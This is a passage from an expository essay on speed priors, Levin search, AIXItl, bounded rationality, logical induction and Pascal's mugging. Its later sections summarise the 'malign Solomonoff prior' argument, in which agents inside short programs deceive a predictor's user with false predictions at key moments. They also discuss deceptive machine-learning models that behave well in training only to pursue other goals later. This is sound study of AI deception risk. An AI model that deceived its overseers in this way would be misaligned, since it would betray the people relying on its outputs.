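Levin designed his search method for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. The method divides its time among programs in the same way as FAST, which Schmidhuber adapted from it, but it also checks their output. Hutter (2002) gives the resulting limit in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. If solving the problem with a program p and checking the answer takes t steps in total, the search ends after at most about 2^(length of p) × t steps.

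In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026, first published in 1984), Levin states that trying candidates in order of increasing Kt, instead of increasing length, solves any search problem as fast as any other method, up to a constant factor. As with FAST, the constant is huge. According to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), this limits the method's use in practice.

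*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, points out that Kt measures the search time and also underlies the speed prior. The same quantity can therefore serve as a waiting time or as the basis for a credence.

Computation time can affect which hypothesis a reasoner should test first without affecting how probable she should think it is. Suppose exactly one of two programs will solve a problem. She has a credence of 0.8 that it is the slow program, which takes 70 minutes, and 0.2 that it is the fast one, which takes 10. If she starts with the fast program, she will need 10 + 0.8 × 70 = 66 minutes on average. If she starts with the slow one, she will need 70 + 0.2 × 10 = 72. She should therefore try the fast program first, although she thinks it will probably fail.

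In general, she minimizes her average waiting time by trying programs in order of credence divided by running time. If her credence in each program is proportional to its weight in M, this ratio is proportional to 2^(-length)/t, which is the program's weight in S_Kt. So she can use the formula for S_Kt to decide what to try next while her credences remain those of M. (This calculation assumes that she knows the running times, which Levin search doesn't need.)

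She also need not believe programs in the order she finds them. Suppose a 30-bit program prints her data in 2^10 steps and a 25-bit program prints them in 2^20. FAST finds the first in phase 40 and the second in phase 45, after about 32 times as much computation. M gives the slower program 32 times the weight of the faster one, and S_Kt does the reverse. But once she has found both, the search is done, and the computation it took is no reason to distrust the program that took longer to find. Only the computation needed to run the programs further still matters.

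Hutter points out that Levin search is effective only if there is a fast way to check answers. A reasoner who uses it for prediction can check that a program prints the past data, but she can't check the program's prediction of the next bit until that bit arrives. The search gives her a list of programs that fit the data, and she still needs credences to choose between their predictions.

### Limiting the agent instead of its hypotheses

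AIXItl is Hutter's computable substitute for AIXI, the ideal agent that plans with a universal prior. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* first considers a version that puts the time limit in the prior. This version mixes only hypotheses whose programs have at most l bits and run for at most t steps, and it chooses actions by their expected reward under the mixture. Hutter considers its guarantee uninteresting in practice. In chess, for example, the agent is guaranteed only to do better than players who search by brute force for a reasonable time, and such players are very poor.

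The final design, AIXItl, limits the agent's own candidate programs to a length of l bits and a running time of t steps per round. Each candidate recommends an action and estimates the total reward it will lead to. Before it acts, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only the candidates that provably never overestimate. In each round it runs the remaining candidates and takes the action with the highest estimate.

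Each AIXItl decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, as in Levin search, because there are about 2^l candidates and each can use t steps. With 100-bit candidates and a limit of a million steps, that is about 10^36 steps per decision. The preparation can take far longer, since checking all proofs of up to 1,000 bits takes on the order of 10^307 steps. AIXItl is therefore no more practical than a speed prior, but it shows that a computable agent can have a time limit without a time penalty in its prior.

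The candidates' estimates must stay below the expected reward under AIXI's prior, which weights hypotheses by length alone. A slow hypothesis can therefore keep its full weight if a candidate can work out what it implies without running it. Hutter's example is a short, slow program for the digits of π. If a longer and much faster program provably gives the same digits, a candidate can use that one instead.

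If no candidate can work out anything about a slow hypothesis in time, the hypothesis adds nothing to the estimates. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) mentions that AIXItl, unlike AIXI, requires rewards that are never negative. With such rewards, leaving out a hypothesis can make an estimate too low but never too high. AIXItl may therefore neglect many of the same slow programs as an agent with a speed prior, but unlike that agent, it can count them at full weight if it has a faster computer or a cleverer proof.

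### Subtracting the cost of computing

I. J. Good defined type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, illustrates the need for it with a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. They propose a standard called *bounded optimality*, under which an agent is optimal if no other program its machine can run would do better in its environment. Running time counts because a program that moves late does worse.

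They prove that in a simple class of problems, with a fixed price c for each unit of time, the best program uses the single procedure with the highest value of

q − c × t

where q is the expected payoff of the action that the procedure recommends and t is its running time. The expected payoff depends on the reasoner's credences, and the cost of computing is a separate term.

Other kinds of time pressure require other formulas. Suppose three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their answers are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The 5-second procedure is best if the deadline is six seconds, and the 7-second one is best if it is eight. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, the 7-second procedure alone is worth only 0.21, because it will probably not finish. Running all three in turn, and using the best answer available when time runs out, is worth 0.25. How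 much value a procedure loses by being slow therefore depends on the deadline, which is unrelated to the hypotheses the reasoner is considering.

A reasoner may not know in advance how long a computation will take, so Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, give the agent credences about running times. In their example, she has to say whether a number below 2^40 is prime. A correct answer within 2^20 steps earns 10, a correct answer after that earns nothing, and passing at once earns 1. Suppose she is sure that a program will give the right answer. If she thinks it has a two-thirds chance of finishing in time, running it is worth about 6.7, so she should run it. If she thinks the chance is one in twenty, running it is worth 0.5, so she should pass. The computation time gives her no reason in either case to change her credence that the number is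 prime.

Their framework also explains why people pay for information that doesn't change their beliefs about the question they care about. Suppose a safe contains a secret worth a million dollars, and its combination is a string of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits doesn't change anyone's credences about the secret, but it reduces the number of possible combinations from about a trillion to about a million. If each attempt costs a tenth of a cent, opening the safe would cost about $550 million on average without the digits and about $520 with them. The digits are valuable because they reduce the computation needed to open the safe, which would be hard to express in a theory that accounted for computation only by lowering credences.

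The framework extends to competition and to plans that can change. In *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), a player's utility can depend on the running time of the other players' programs as well as her own. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014) considers an agent who commits to a long computation and learns partway through that the rest is unnecessary.

### A bet on a slow hypothesis

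Suppose an instrument is about to display a four-digit number, and a reasoner wins 100 if she names it correctly. She has a credence of 0.8 in a slow hypothesis and 0.2 in a fast one. She knows that the fast hypothesis predicts 4,071 and that the slow one predicts a different number, but she would have to run the slow one to learn which. If she guessed its prediction without running it, she would almost certainly be wrong, because there are thousands of possibilities.

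If running the slow hypothesis costs 70, running it is worth 0.8 × 100 − 70 = 10. Betting on 4,071 is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20, so she should bet on 4,071 even though she thinks it is probably wrong. If running the slow hypothesis costs only 10, her credences are the same, but running it is worth 80 − 10 = 70, so she should run it and bet on the result.

Now suppose that she uses a speed prior and that the slow program takes 32 times as long as the fast one. The prior divides the odds for the slow hypothesis by 32, from 4 to 1 in its favour to 8 to 1 against it, so her credence in it falls to about 0.11. She will bet on 4,071 whether the computation costs 70 or 10. (The fast program would cost about 2 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, which doesn't affect either choice.)

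With the penalty, she chooses the right action in the first case but overestimates her chance of winning, which she puts at 89 per cent when it is 20 per cent on the original credences. She would pay 50 for a ticket that pays 100 if the number is 4,071, and would lose 30 on average. A reasoner who kept the original credences would refuse the ticket, but would also name 4,071 if she had to name a number for free.

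The second case goes wrong more obviously. The speed prior would lead her to bet on 4,071 even if the computation were free, because she gives the slow hypothesis's number only an 11 per cent chance of winning. If she also subtracted the cost of computing from her expected winnings, she would count that cost twice.

### What a limited reasoner can afford to believe

A defender of speed priors can question where the credence of 0.8 came from. By Bayes' rule, the reasoner can raise her credence in the slow hypothesis for fitting the past data only if she knows that it fits them, and to find out she may have to run it on all of them. If the next prediction alone costs 70, this could cost thousands. She may therefore be unable to afford the computation needed to reach the credence she was supposed to use in deciding what to spend.

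The objection is good because a limited reasoner usually hasn't tested most slow programs and should have little confidence in them. Suppose M gives a slow program four times the weight of a fast one, and the data so far are 20 bits. The reasoner has checked that the fast program prints them but hasn't run the slow one. If she treats the slow program like an arbitrary program, with about a one in 2^20 chance of printing the right 20 bits, the odds favor the fast program by about 262,000 to 1. Her uncertainty lowers the slow program's weight far more than the speed prior's factor of 32 would.

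But the reason for the low credence is that the program is untested, not that it is slow. If a colleague with a faster computer tells her that the slow program fits all 20 bits, the odds return to 4 to 1 in its favour. Under the speed prior they would still be 8 to 1 against it. A fast program that she hasn't tried deserves the same low credence until she tests it, although testing it is cheap. (Being fast isn't enough to make a hypothesis cheap to find, since it may depend on a hidden seed.)

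The reasoner can also ignore untested programs without assuming they are false. Suppose that among the programs she has run and found to fit the data, those that predict a 0 next have nine times the total weight of those that predict a 1. If she has no reason to think the untested programs are different, she should expect the ones that fit to divide in the same ratio. Her credence in a 0 is then 90 per cent whether or not she counts them. She may even think that one of the untested programs probably produced the data. This reasoning fails if she knows of a relevant difference in the slow, untested programs, such as that one of them is a well-supported physical theory that predicts a 1.

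Evidence for a slow hypothesis can also take little computation to check. The chemists in the earlier example can trust quantum mechanics for a whole glass of water because it works for atoms and small molecules, where the calculations are manageable. Here, the reasoner can reach a credence of 0.8 even though the next prediction costs 70.

Computing costs may still affect a reasoner's credences by limiting how much evidence she examines. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent who has to guess a hidden bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, from a series of noisy signals. Suppose each signal is right 80 per cent of the time and reading one costs a tenth of the prize. Reading two more signals after the first would raise her chance of guessing correctly from 80 per cent to about 90, but would cost a fifth of the prize, so she should stop. She will then guess whatever the first signal suggested,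 even if the next hundred would have contradicted it. Halpern and colleagues use this to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions. Her credence of 0.8 is nevertheless correct for the one signal she has read, because the cost of reading more doesn't change how strongly that signal supports her guess.

### Credences about unfinished calculations

The betting example assumes that the reasoner can know a program and still be uncertain about what it will print. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. A perfectly coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1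 = 2, without calculating anything.

Garrabrant and colleagues replace this demand with one that a limited reasoner can meet. They treat her credences as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement is worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a credence of 0.5. The prices change daily, while a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. Her credences satisfy the *logical induction criterion* if no trader can make unlimited profits from her prices by following a polynomial-time strategy that risks only a limited amount.

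Suppose, for example, that she kept pricing shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for larger and larger n. If about a tenth of the digits are sevens, a trader could sell her these shares over and over and make an average of about 40 cents on each. To avoid this, she must let her prices approach 10 cents. If no fast method predicts the distant digits, no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can profit much from that price, and she can keep it until she has time to calculate the digit.

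If a market paid out only when someone proved a statement, the statement's price would reflect how likely it is to be proved, not how likely it is to be true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that logical induction avoids this by valuing shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" that is consistent with elementary logic and what has been proved so far. This keeps the prices of a statement and its negation adding up to about a dollar, even if neither can be proved.

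In the bet on the four-digit number, the reasoner can therefore keep her credence of 0.8 in the slow hypothesis and spread it over the thousands of numbers it might predict, giving each less than a hundredth of a per cent, compared with 20 per cent for 4,071. Without a time penalty, she can act on these credences at once, and if she later runs the slow program, she can move nearly all of the 0.8 to a single number.

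Garrabrant and colleagues limit the computing time of the traders, not the running time of the hypotheses about the data. They prove that the reasoner's credences approach a limit that dominates M, which no speed prior does. A reasoner that does only a finite amount of computation each day can therefore avoid permanently penalizing slow programs by more than a constant factor.

This result has little practical use at present. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and that its good properties may take an extremely long time to appear. They also note that it doesn't select which questions to work on, so the reasoner can't use it to determine whether running the slow program is worth 70.

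### Deciding what to compute

The value of a computation depends on how likely it is to change the reasoner's choice. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, considers a person who can take either $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a given 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. About one in 1,150 numbers of this size is prime, so if she knows nothing else about the number, the bet is worth almost $200. Testing the number would change her choice only if it is prime, and would then gain her $100, so the test is worth about nine cents. But if she thinks someone chose the number to be prime with a probability of one half, both options are worth $100 without a test. With a test she can expect $150, so the test is worth $50.

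To use this rule, she has to estimate how long the test will take and how likely it is to change her mind, and making these estimates takes time too. She might look for a faster test or buy a book about prime numbers, but then she has to decide how long to spend on that. Lipman quotes the statistician L. J. Savage, who asked in 1967 whether decision theory can allow for the cost of thinking or whether this would lead to a paradox. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* raises a similar problem for Good's type II rationality, because choosing the best way to deliberate about a decision may take much more computation than the decision itself.

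Lipman shows that the regress does not make the theory inconsistent. He starts with the agent's possible actions, then adds every way she could investigate them, every way she could investigate those investigations, and so on, beyond every finite level if necessary. Eventually the process reaches a set of options that already includes every way of investigating its own members. The agent then chooses whichever option in this set seems best to her. The theorist, not the agent, has to work through the infinite construction. To represent the agent's uncertainty, Lipman, like Halpern and colleagues, allows her to consider logically impossible states possible, such as one in which a certain composite number is prime.

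Lipman's result shows that a limited agent can coherently be said to choose the best option as she sees it, but it doesn't give her a method for choosing. Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by evaluating whole programs instead of single deliberations. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess. No one has to justify each of that program's deliberations, but someone has to find the program, and Russell and Subramanian admit that they can't yet identify it. For simpler problems, such as sorting mail under time pressure, they show how a designer can construct the best program.

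A speed prior has the advantage of giving the reasoner a rule that she can apply without first deciding what to think about. Levin's timetable has the same advantage, as does a simpler rule such as giving up on any program after a million steps. All these rules will sometimes waste time or stop too soon, but she can follow the timetable or the step limit without treating the programs she skips as less likely to be true.

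### When a penalized credence is good enough

In the betting example, we can work out exactly which penalty would lead to the right action. Let S be the prize and C the cost of running the slow hypothesis, with C less than S. Assume that the two hypotheses share all the credence and that the fast one costs nothing to run. If p is the credence in the slow hypothesis, running it is worth p × S − C, and relying on the fast one is worth (1 − p) × S. The first amount is larger exactly when the odds p/(1 − p) are greater than

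(S + C)/(S − C)

So if she divides the odds by this number and then backs whichever hypothesis comes out ahead, she will always make the right choice. The odds before the division are 4 to 1 in each of these cases:

| Case | Prize | Cost of the slow prediction | Right divisor | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bet | 100 | 70 | 5.67 | Fast |
| Cheaper computer | 100 | 10 | 1.22 | Slow |
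| Larger prize | 1,000 | 70 | 1.15 | Slow |
| A colleague supplies the result | 100 | 0 | 1 | Slow |
| Cost close to the prize | 100 | 94 | 32.3 | Fast |

A speed prior would use 32 in every row, because that is the ratio of the running times. This is about right only when the slow prediction costs nearly as much as the prize. A cheaper computer reduces the cost of both programs but leaves the ratio of their running times unchanged, and the size of the prize does not enter into the ratio at all. (If there were no upper limit on prizes, the rule that subtracts costs could also get into trouble, by recommending an enormous computation for a tiny chance of a big enough win.)

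A penalized credence is therefore a fair substitute for counting computation time in the decision itself when the reasoner repeatedly faces the same kind of decision, with similar stakes and the same equipment. For example, a forecasting office that must publish every hour has no time to run a model that takes a day. It will publish the same forecasts whether it gives that model zero weight or considers it the most accurate in the world. A penalty also does little harm if the reasoner uses the weights only to choose which program to run next, because it then affects only the order in which the reasoner runs them.

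If the two offices get a computer that runs the model in ten minutes, the second will start using the model immediately, while the first will have to work out how much weight the model would have had without the penalty. The same happens if another office sends over the finished forecast, or if someone asks whether the model is worth improving. The first office could prepare by recording the penalty next to each weight, so that it can remove the penalty later. But it would then have separate records of what it believes and how much computing each model takes, just like the second office.

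## Time penalties as protection against huge stakes and hostile hypotheses

People claim that a time penalty has practical benefits besides saving computation. Under M, short programs can describe worlds with astronomically large stakes, and these worlds can dominate a reasoner's decisions even though she thinks they are extremely unlikely. Some short programs may also contain intelligent agents who try to manipulate anyone who uses M. Both kinds of program usually run for a very long time, so penalizing running time seems to offer some protection against them.

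### Pascal's mugging

In Yudkowsky's post *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our simulated world to kill 3^^^^3 people. One arrow means exponentiation, and each added arrow means repeating the previous operation. 3^^3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes. 3^^^^3 adds one more level of repetition.

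A short program can define 3^^^^3 despite its size, so the mugger's story has a probability under M that is tiny but far larger than 1/3^^^^3. Even if the story added as many bits to the program as the Bible has letters, multiplying 3^^^^3 by the resulting probability would hardly reduce it. A reasoner who maximizes the expected number of lives saved will therefore hand over the money, unless an equally large consideration counts against paying.

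The problem arises even without a mugger. Suppose that for every whole number k, some program fits all her data and describes a world with utility 2^k. The program needs, say, 500 bits plus about 2 log2 k bits to specify k, so its weight in M is about 2^(-500)/k^2. It adds about 2^(k-500)/k^2 to her expected utility, which is more than 1 for every k above about 520, so the total is infinite. If other programs describe equally extreme losses, the total has no definite value.

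A steeper penalty on length would not help. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), Peter de Blanc considers priors that give each computable hypothesis a probability no lower than some positive number that can be calculated from its position in a list. He proves that under any such prior, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

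The proof takes the first j programs in the list and picks the one that outputs the largest number. As j grows, this number repeatedly exceeds any computable function of j, for much the same reason that Busy Beaver running times do. De Blanc turns each of these programs into a hypothesis that agrees with all the data so far and then leads to an outcome at least as extreme as the number. The probabilities of these hypotheses can fall only at a computable rate, so infinitely many of them each add a term with absolute value at least 1 to the sum.

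In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly. If its utility function depends on its observations, is computable and has no upper bound, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, so the agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies. He suggests avoiding this by bounding the utility function, making it uncomputable, having it depend on something other than observations, or considering fewer hypotheses.

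### What dividing by running time achieves

A time penalty avoids the theorem by violating its assumption that the prior has a positive computable lower bound. A program's running time can exceed any computable function of its length, so weights that shrink with running time can fall below any such bound.

This doesn't yet show that expected utility converges. Suppose, however, that a world computed in t steps has a utility between −c × t and c × t, for some constant c. This is reasonable if only people matter and simulating each person takes at least a certain number of steps. If we weight each program p by 2^(-length of p)/t, the sum of the absolute contributions is

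Σ 2^(-length of p)/t × |utility of p| ≤ Σ 2^(-length of p)/t × c × t = c × Σ 2^(-length of p) ≤ c

The last step holds because the weights 2^(-length) add up to at most one. After data arrive, the reasoner divides by the total weight of the programs that fit them, which raises the limit but keeps it finite.

Here t has to count all the steps needed to compute the whole history, including the future. If the penalty covered only the time to print the data so far, a program could print them quickly and then take 3^^^^3 steps to compute the mugger's victims.

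With the penalty, the mugger gains nothing by threatening more people once his world takes much longer to compute than the ordinary one, because each additional victim adds to the running time as well as the stakes. But the expected loss may already be enormous by then. Suppose the ordinary world takes 10^120 steps, the source of the earlier 399-bit penalty, and that simulating one human life takes 10^25 steps. If the mugger's story adds d bits to the ordinary world's program, the expected loss approaches

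2^(-d) × 10^120/10^25 = 2^(-d) × 10^95 lives

as the number of victims grows. For a story that adds 200 bits, this is about 6 × 10^34 lives. It falls below one life only if the story adds at least 316 bits. The time penalty makes the sum finite, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoner can keep her five dollars.

### When utility grows faster than running time

The assumption that utility grows no faster than t may also be false. Someone might value friendships as well as people, and N people can form about N^2/2 pairs. An agent with stranger values might care about the size of a number on a screen, and t steps are enough to write a number with about t digits. The table shows whether expected utility is guaranteed to converge when the amount in the first column is the most utility that programs can reach.

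| Largest utility of a world computed in t steps | Weight 2^(-length) | Weight 2^(-length)/t | Weight 2^(-length)/t^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proportional to t | No | Yes | Yes |
| Proportional to t^2 | No | No | Yes |
| Proportional to 10^t | No | No | No |

The limit is sharp. With a penalty of 1/t, even a utility of t × log t is too large for expected utility to converge. The slowest halting program of n bits runs for BB(n) steps, and a fixed number of extra bits can turn it into a program that creates valuable things for as long as it runs. This program contributes 2^(-n) × log BB(n) to expected utility, up to a constant factor. The contribution grows without limit as n increases, because BB(n) eventually exceeds every computable function of n. The same is true for any other computable factor in place of log t that grows without limit, however slowly.

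The penalty therefore has to be at least as steep as the reasoner's utility function. Two people who agreed on all the evidence would need different priors to keep their expected utilities finite if one cared about the number of people and the other about the number of friendships. This makes sense if the penalty is part of a decision rule, but it is strange if the prior is supposed to express how likely each world is.

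The protection also disappears if she has any doubt about the penalty. Suppose she is 99 per cent confident that a speed prior is the right one and gives the remaining 1 per cent to M. Her expected utility is then 99 per cent of a finite number plus 1 per cent of an infinite or undefined one. She can't protect herself by treating the time penalty as a well-supported hypothesis about the world, because she would have to be certain of it.

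### Bounded utility and the leverage penalty

A bounded utility function gives a finite expected utility under any prior, so the reasoner can keep whatever credences she thinks are correct. For instance, the value of a world with N people might be 1 − e^(−N/N0), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. The mugger can then threaten a loss of at most 1, and because she gives the threat a tiny probability, her expected loss is also tiny.

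However, very large populations then have almost the same value. If N0 is ten billion and a civilization has 10^20 people, losing all but 10^15 of them would lower its value by less than 10^(-43,000), whereas shrinking to 10^8 people would lower it by 0.99. The reasoner would therefore sacrifice 99.999 per cent of the population to avoid a one in 10^40,000 chance of shrinking to 10^8. With a larger N0, the same problem arises at larger populations.

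Bounded utilities don't guarantee that there is a best policy, either. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a version of AIXI with general utility functions and requires them to be continuous, which roughly means that what happens far enough in the future makes little difference. In the paper's example of a utility function that isn't continuous, pressing a button one step later is always better, but never pressing it is worst. No policy is then best, and this can happen even if all the utilities lie between 0 and 1.

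The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different remedy, now known as the leverage penalty. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* describes a version in which the chance that someone will have the power to affect 10^n people is roughly 1 in 10^n, because hardly anyone can have that much power over others. When the mugger adds victims, the probability falls in the same proportion, so the expected loss stays the same.

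Unlike a time penalty, the leverage penalty doesn't apply to everything that takes a lot of computation. It doesn't penalize a distant galaxy full of people whom the reasoner can't affect, or a long calculation of the digits of π. It also rests on a claim about her position in the world, which could be true or false. But the mugger can try to avoid the penalty by changing his story. He might claim to be running 3^^^^3 copies of her present situation, all of which will end well if she pays. Every copy would face the same choice, so her position wouldn't be unusual. He could also threaten one person with an immensely long period of suffering, which would avoid the penalty unless it counted moments of experience instead of people.

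*Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* argues for a similar decline based on the size of the mugger's world. It assumes a prior probability proportional to 1/n that this world has size n, then multiplies by another 1/n because a world of size n could simulate about n different sizes of universe, of which ours is only one. The plausibility of the story then falls as 1/n^2, faster than the stakes rise. The argument is about what the world is likely to be like, so it at least has the right form for changing a credence. But like the speed prior, it works only if the reasoner is certain of it. If the reasoner gives even a small credence to M, which assigns far more than 1/n^2 to numbers like 3^^^^3, the large worlds dominate again.

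### Agents inside short programs

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that M gives substantial weight to programs whose output intelligent agents control. Mark Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out his argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. A short program computes a universe with simple laws for long enough that intelligent life evolves. The program takes its output from some place in that universe, for example by reading one cell at regular intervals.
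2. The inhabitants discover their own physics and realize that beings elsewhere may use M to make decisions. They work out where a short program would be likely to read its output and take control of those places.
3. They simulate the user of M and output her data correctly, so their program keeps its weight while its rivals drop out.
4. When she faces an important decision, they switch to a false prediction that will lead her to do what they want.

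Xu uses the Game of Life, a simple cellular automaton, to estimate how short such a program could be. He allows about 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to life and 2 for the reading procedure. He suggests 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range for the total. These are guesses, since nobody knows which starting patterns would lead to intelligent life.

A program that simulates our universe honestly must also specify which camera or other sensor produced the data. The agents can work this out by reasoning about who is likely to use M and for what. Xu suggests that only one in a million to one in a billion universes use a version of M that favours these particular agents, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. By concentrating on such cases, the agents gain about 30 to 40 bits over the honest program, which has to contain this information. The agents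 compute it instead, and M doesn't penalize computation. Switching to false predictions doesn't require extra code either, because the agents decide to do it themselves.

M's guarantee still limits how often hostile hypotheses can mislead a predictor. If the honest program is 2,000 bits long, a predictor that uses M makes at most 2,000 errors. But the guarantee doesn't limit the harm from each error, and one false prediction at the wrong moment may be enough to do serious harm.

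There are reasons to doubt that the agents could do this. Nothing inside their universe shows where the program reads its output, and much of the output may already exist before life evolves. Xu replies that an honest program also needs a complicated reading procedure, so the agents' program only has to be simple by comparison. A participant in the discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that understanding a predictor well enough to control it must take less computing power than using it. Another replies that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem can differ greatly in efficiency. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a critic later gives the argument some credence but keeps many reservations.

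### Whether a time penalty would stop them

The case for a time penalty is that the agents' universe may have a short program but takes a lot of computation to run. Before the agents can output any useful bits, life has to arise in their universe, and they have to learn its laws, take control of the places that matter and simulate other universes. Unlike M, a speed prior penalizes all this computation.

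However, if the agents make their program a million times slower than the honest one, it loses only 20 bits under S_Kt, too few to cancel an advantage of 30 to 40 bits. As in the earlier comparison of programs A and B, preparation time also matters less as data accumulate, because life has to evolve only once.

The honest program may be the slower one. If it computes our whole universe in 10^120 steps, its time penalty is 399 bits. If the agents' smaller universe takes 10^90 steps, their program's penalty is 299 bits, so S_Kt moves the odds in their favour by a factor of 2^100. Simulating quantum physics exactly on a classical reference machine would make the honest program even slower. Agents in a classical universe could invent fast approximations, as our scientists do, and their program wouldn't need to include them because running it produces the agents who invent them. An honest program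 can use approximations too, but it has to include them or a method of finding them.

A steeper penalty helps only if the agents' hostile program is slower than the honest one. Suppose an honest program of 1,000 bits takes a billion steps to print a million bits of data, and a hostile program is 35 bits shorter but takes twice as long. Dividing by t^35 instead of t would cancel the hostile program's advantage. But if the honest program were the one that took twice as long, the same change would increase the hostile program's advantage by 34 bits.

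If the penalty is too steep, it favors a program that simply contains the data. Suppose each step adds a full bit to a program's total. The honest program then totals about a billion bits, while a memorized table of the data totals about two million, half for its length and half for the time needed to print it. The table fits every past observation but doesn't help predict the next one. Under S_Kt, the honest program totals about 1,030 bits and the table more than a million. A penalty of 1/t^35 also leaves the honest program far ahead of the table, so there is some room between a penalty that is too weak and one that is too steep. How much depends on the running times of the honest and hostile programs, which we don't know.

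A reviewer commenting beneath Xu's essay argues that the threat can arise for any reasoner who prefers simple explanations, treats hypotheses as explanations of her own observations and is clever enough to work out who might be simulating her, so it isn't specific to M. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* also holds that Solomonoff induction isn't essential to the threat. If this is right, a time penalty would at best make one form of the problem less likely.

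Xu also mentions a defence that doesn't involve running time. The user could choose her reference machine based on precise historical details that would be hard for anyone else to simulate. The agents then couldn't tell which version of M to target. This defence might fail if the agents had enough computing power or if agents in different universes cooperated.

### Fast models in machine learning

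A similar debate concerns machine learning models. Many models can fit the same training data, so it matters which ones the training process favors. Evan Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* presents arguments for and against favoring fast ones. He uses "speed prior" in the looser sense noted earlier, for a penalty on the time a trained model takes to answer rather than the time a program takes to generate the world.

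One danger is a deceptive model, which behaves well in training only because it has worked out that this will help it pursue another goal later. A preference for speed might favour an honest model, because a deceptive one has to work out why it should do the task as well as how. Hubinger replies that a model with memory could store its reason for doing the task and look it up when needed, which takes very little time. The honest model might also need a longer description, in which case the result would depend on how the prior balances speed against length.

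He also discusses the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Training might produce a component that translates the model's knowledge directly into answers, or one that predicts what a human would say. The translator might be faster, because it can reuse the model's own calculations, while the imitator has to simulate a person's reasoning for each question. But the translator could need a much longer description, and a prior must also penalize length to avoid memorized tables.

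Memorization is his main example of how fast models can fail on new cases. Suppose a model learns to simulate balls bouncing in a box, and in the training data each ball collides only with its neighbours. The fastest model checks only neighbouring balls for collisions, so it fails when the balls mix. A short program would be more likely to apply the same rule to every pair. Hubinger replies that more varied training data would include distant balls colliding. One reader adds that lookup tables aren't always fastest if speed means circuit depth. A circuit can tell whether a number is odd from its last digit alone, but looking up the answer in a table takes more layers as the table grows.

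A fast model may also contain a search for other algorithms. The quickest search usually won't find the fastest algorithm, because it tends to stop at one that is easy to specify. The preference for speed would then apply to the search but not to the algorithm it finds. Hubinger notes that a preference for simplicity has a similar problem, because the simplest search might not use the same measure of simplicity.

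He thinks physics favours simplicity, since the laws of particle physics fit on a page but are very hard to simulate. But he also points out that brains have plenty of memory but run slowly, and that evolution has selected living things for energy efficiency, so a preference for speed may suit many of the things we want to predict. He doubts that a preference for speed could solve these safety problems alone, but expects that moving towards it would probably make models safer, though perhaps less capable.

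### Choosing a prior for its consequences

An engineer can reasonably prefer to train fast models because they are safer. She need not believe that the world can be computed quickly, because she is only choosing a tool. She can likewise build a predictor that uses S_Kt while her own credences follow M, as long as she remembers that the predictor's probabilities are not her own credences.

A reasoner who lets the penalty determine her credences has to accept its other consequences. Yudkowsky says of penalizing computations for their time and space requirements: "This is a hack that solves the problem, but is it true?" He asks whether he should then believe that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, or that the universe is a rough simulation of his own mind, since either would take less computation. Protection from muggers is a practical benefit and gives no reason to believe either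 claim.

One could object that choosing a bounded utility function to make the sums converge is just as opportunistic. If she cares about every additional person equally, a bounded function misrepresents her values. But this mistake would affect only her choices, not her beliefs about galaxies or about whether the mugger is telling the truth.

Hostile programs are a different case because they threaten the accuracy of her predictions as well as her interests. If she thinks they are less likely to have produced her data than M implies, she can lower their weight for that reason, whether they are fast or slow. If she agrees with M, she believes such a program may be producing her data, and lowering its weight would mean ignoring a danger she considers real. She could instead limit which decisions depend on her predictions.
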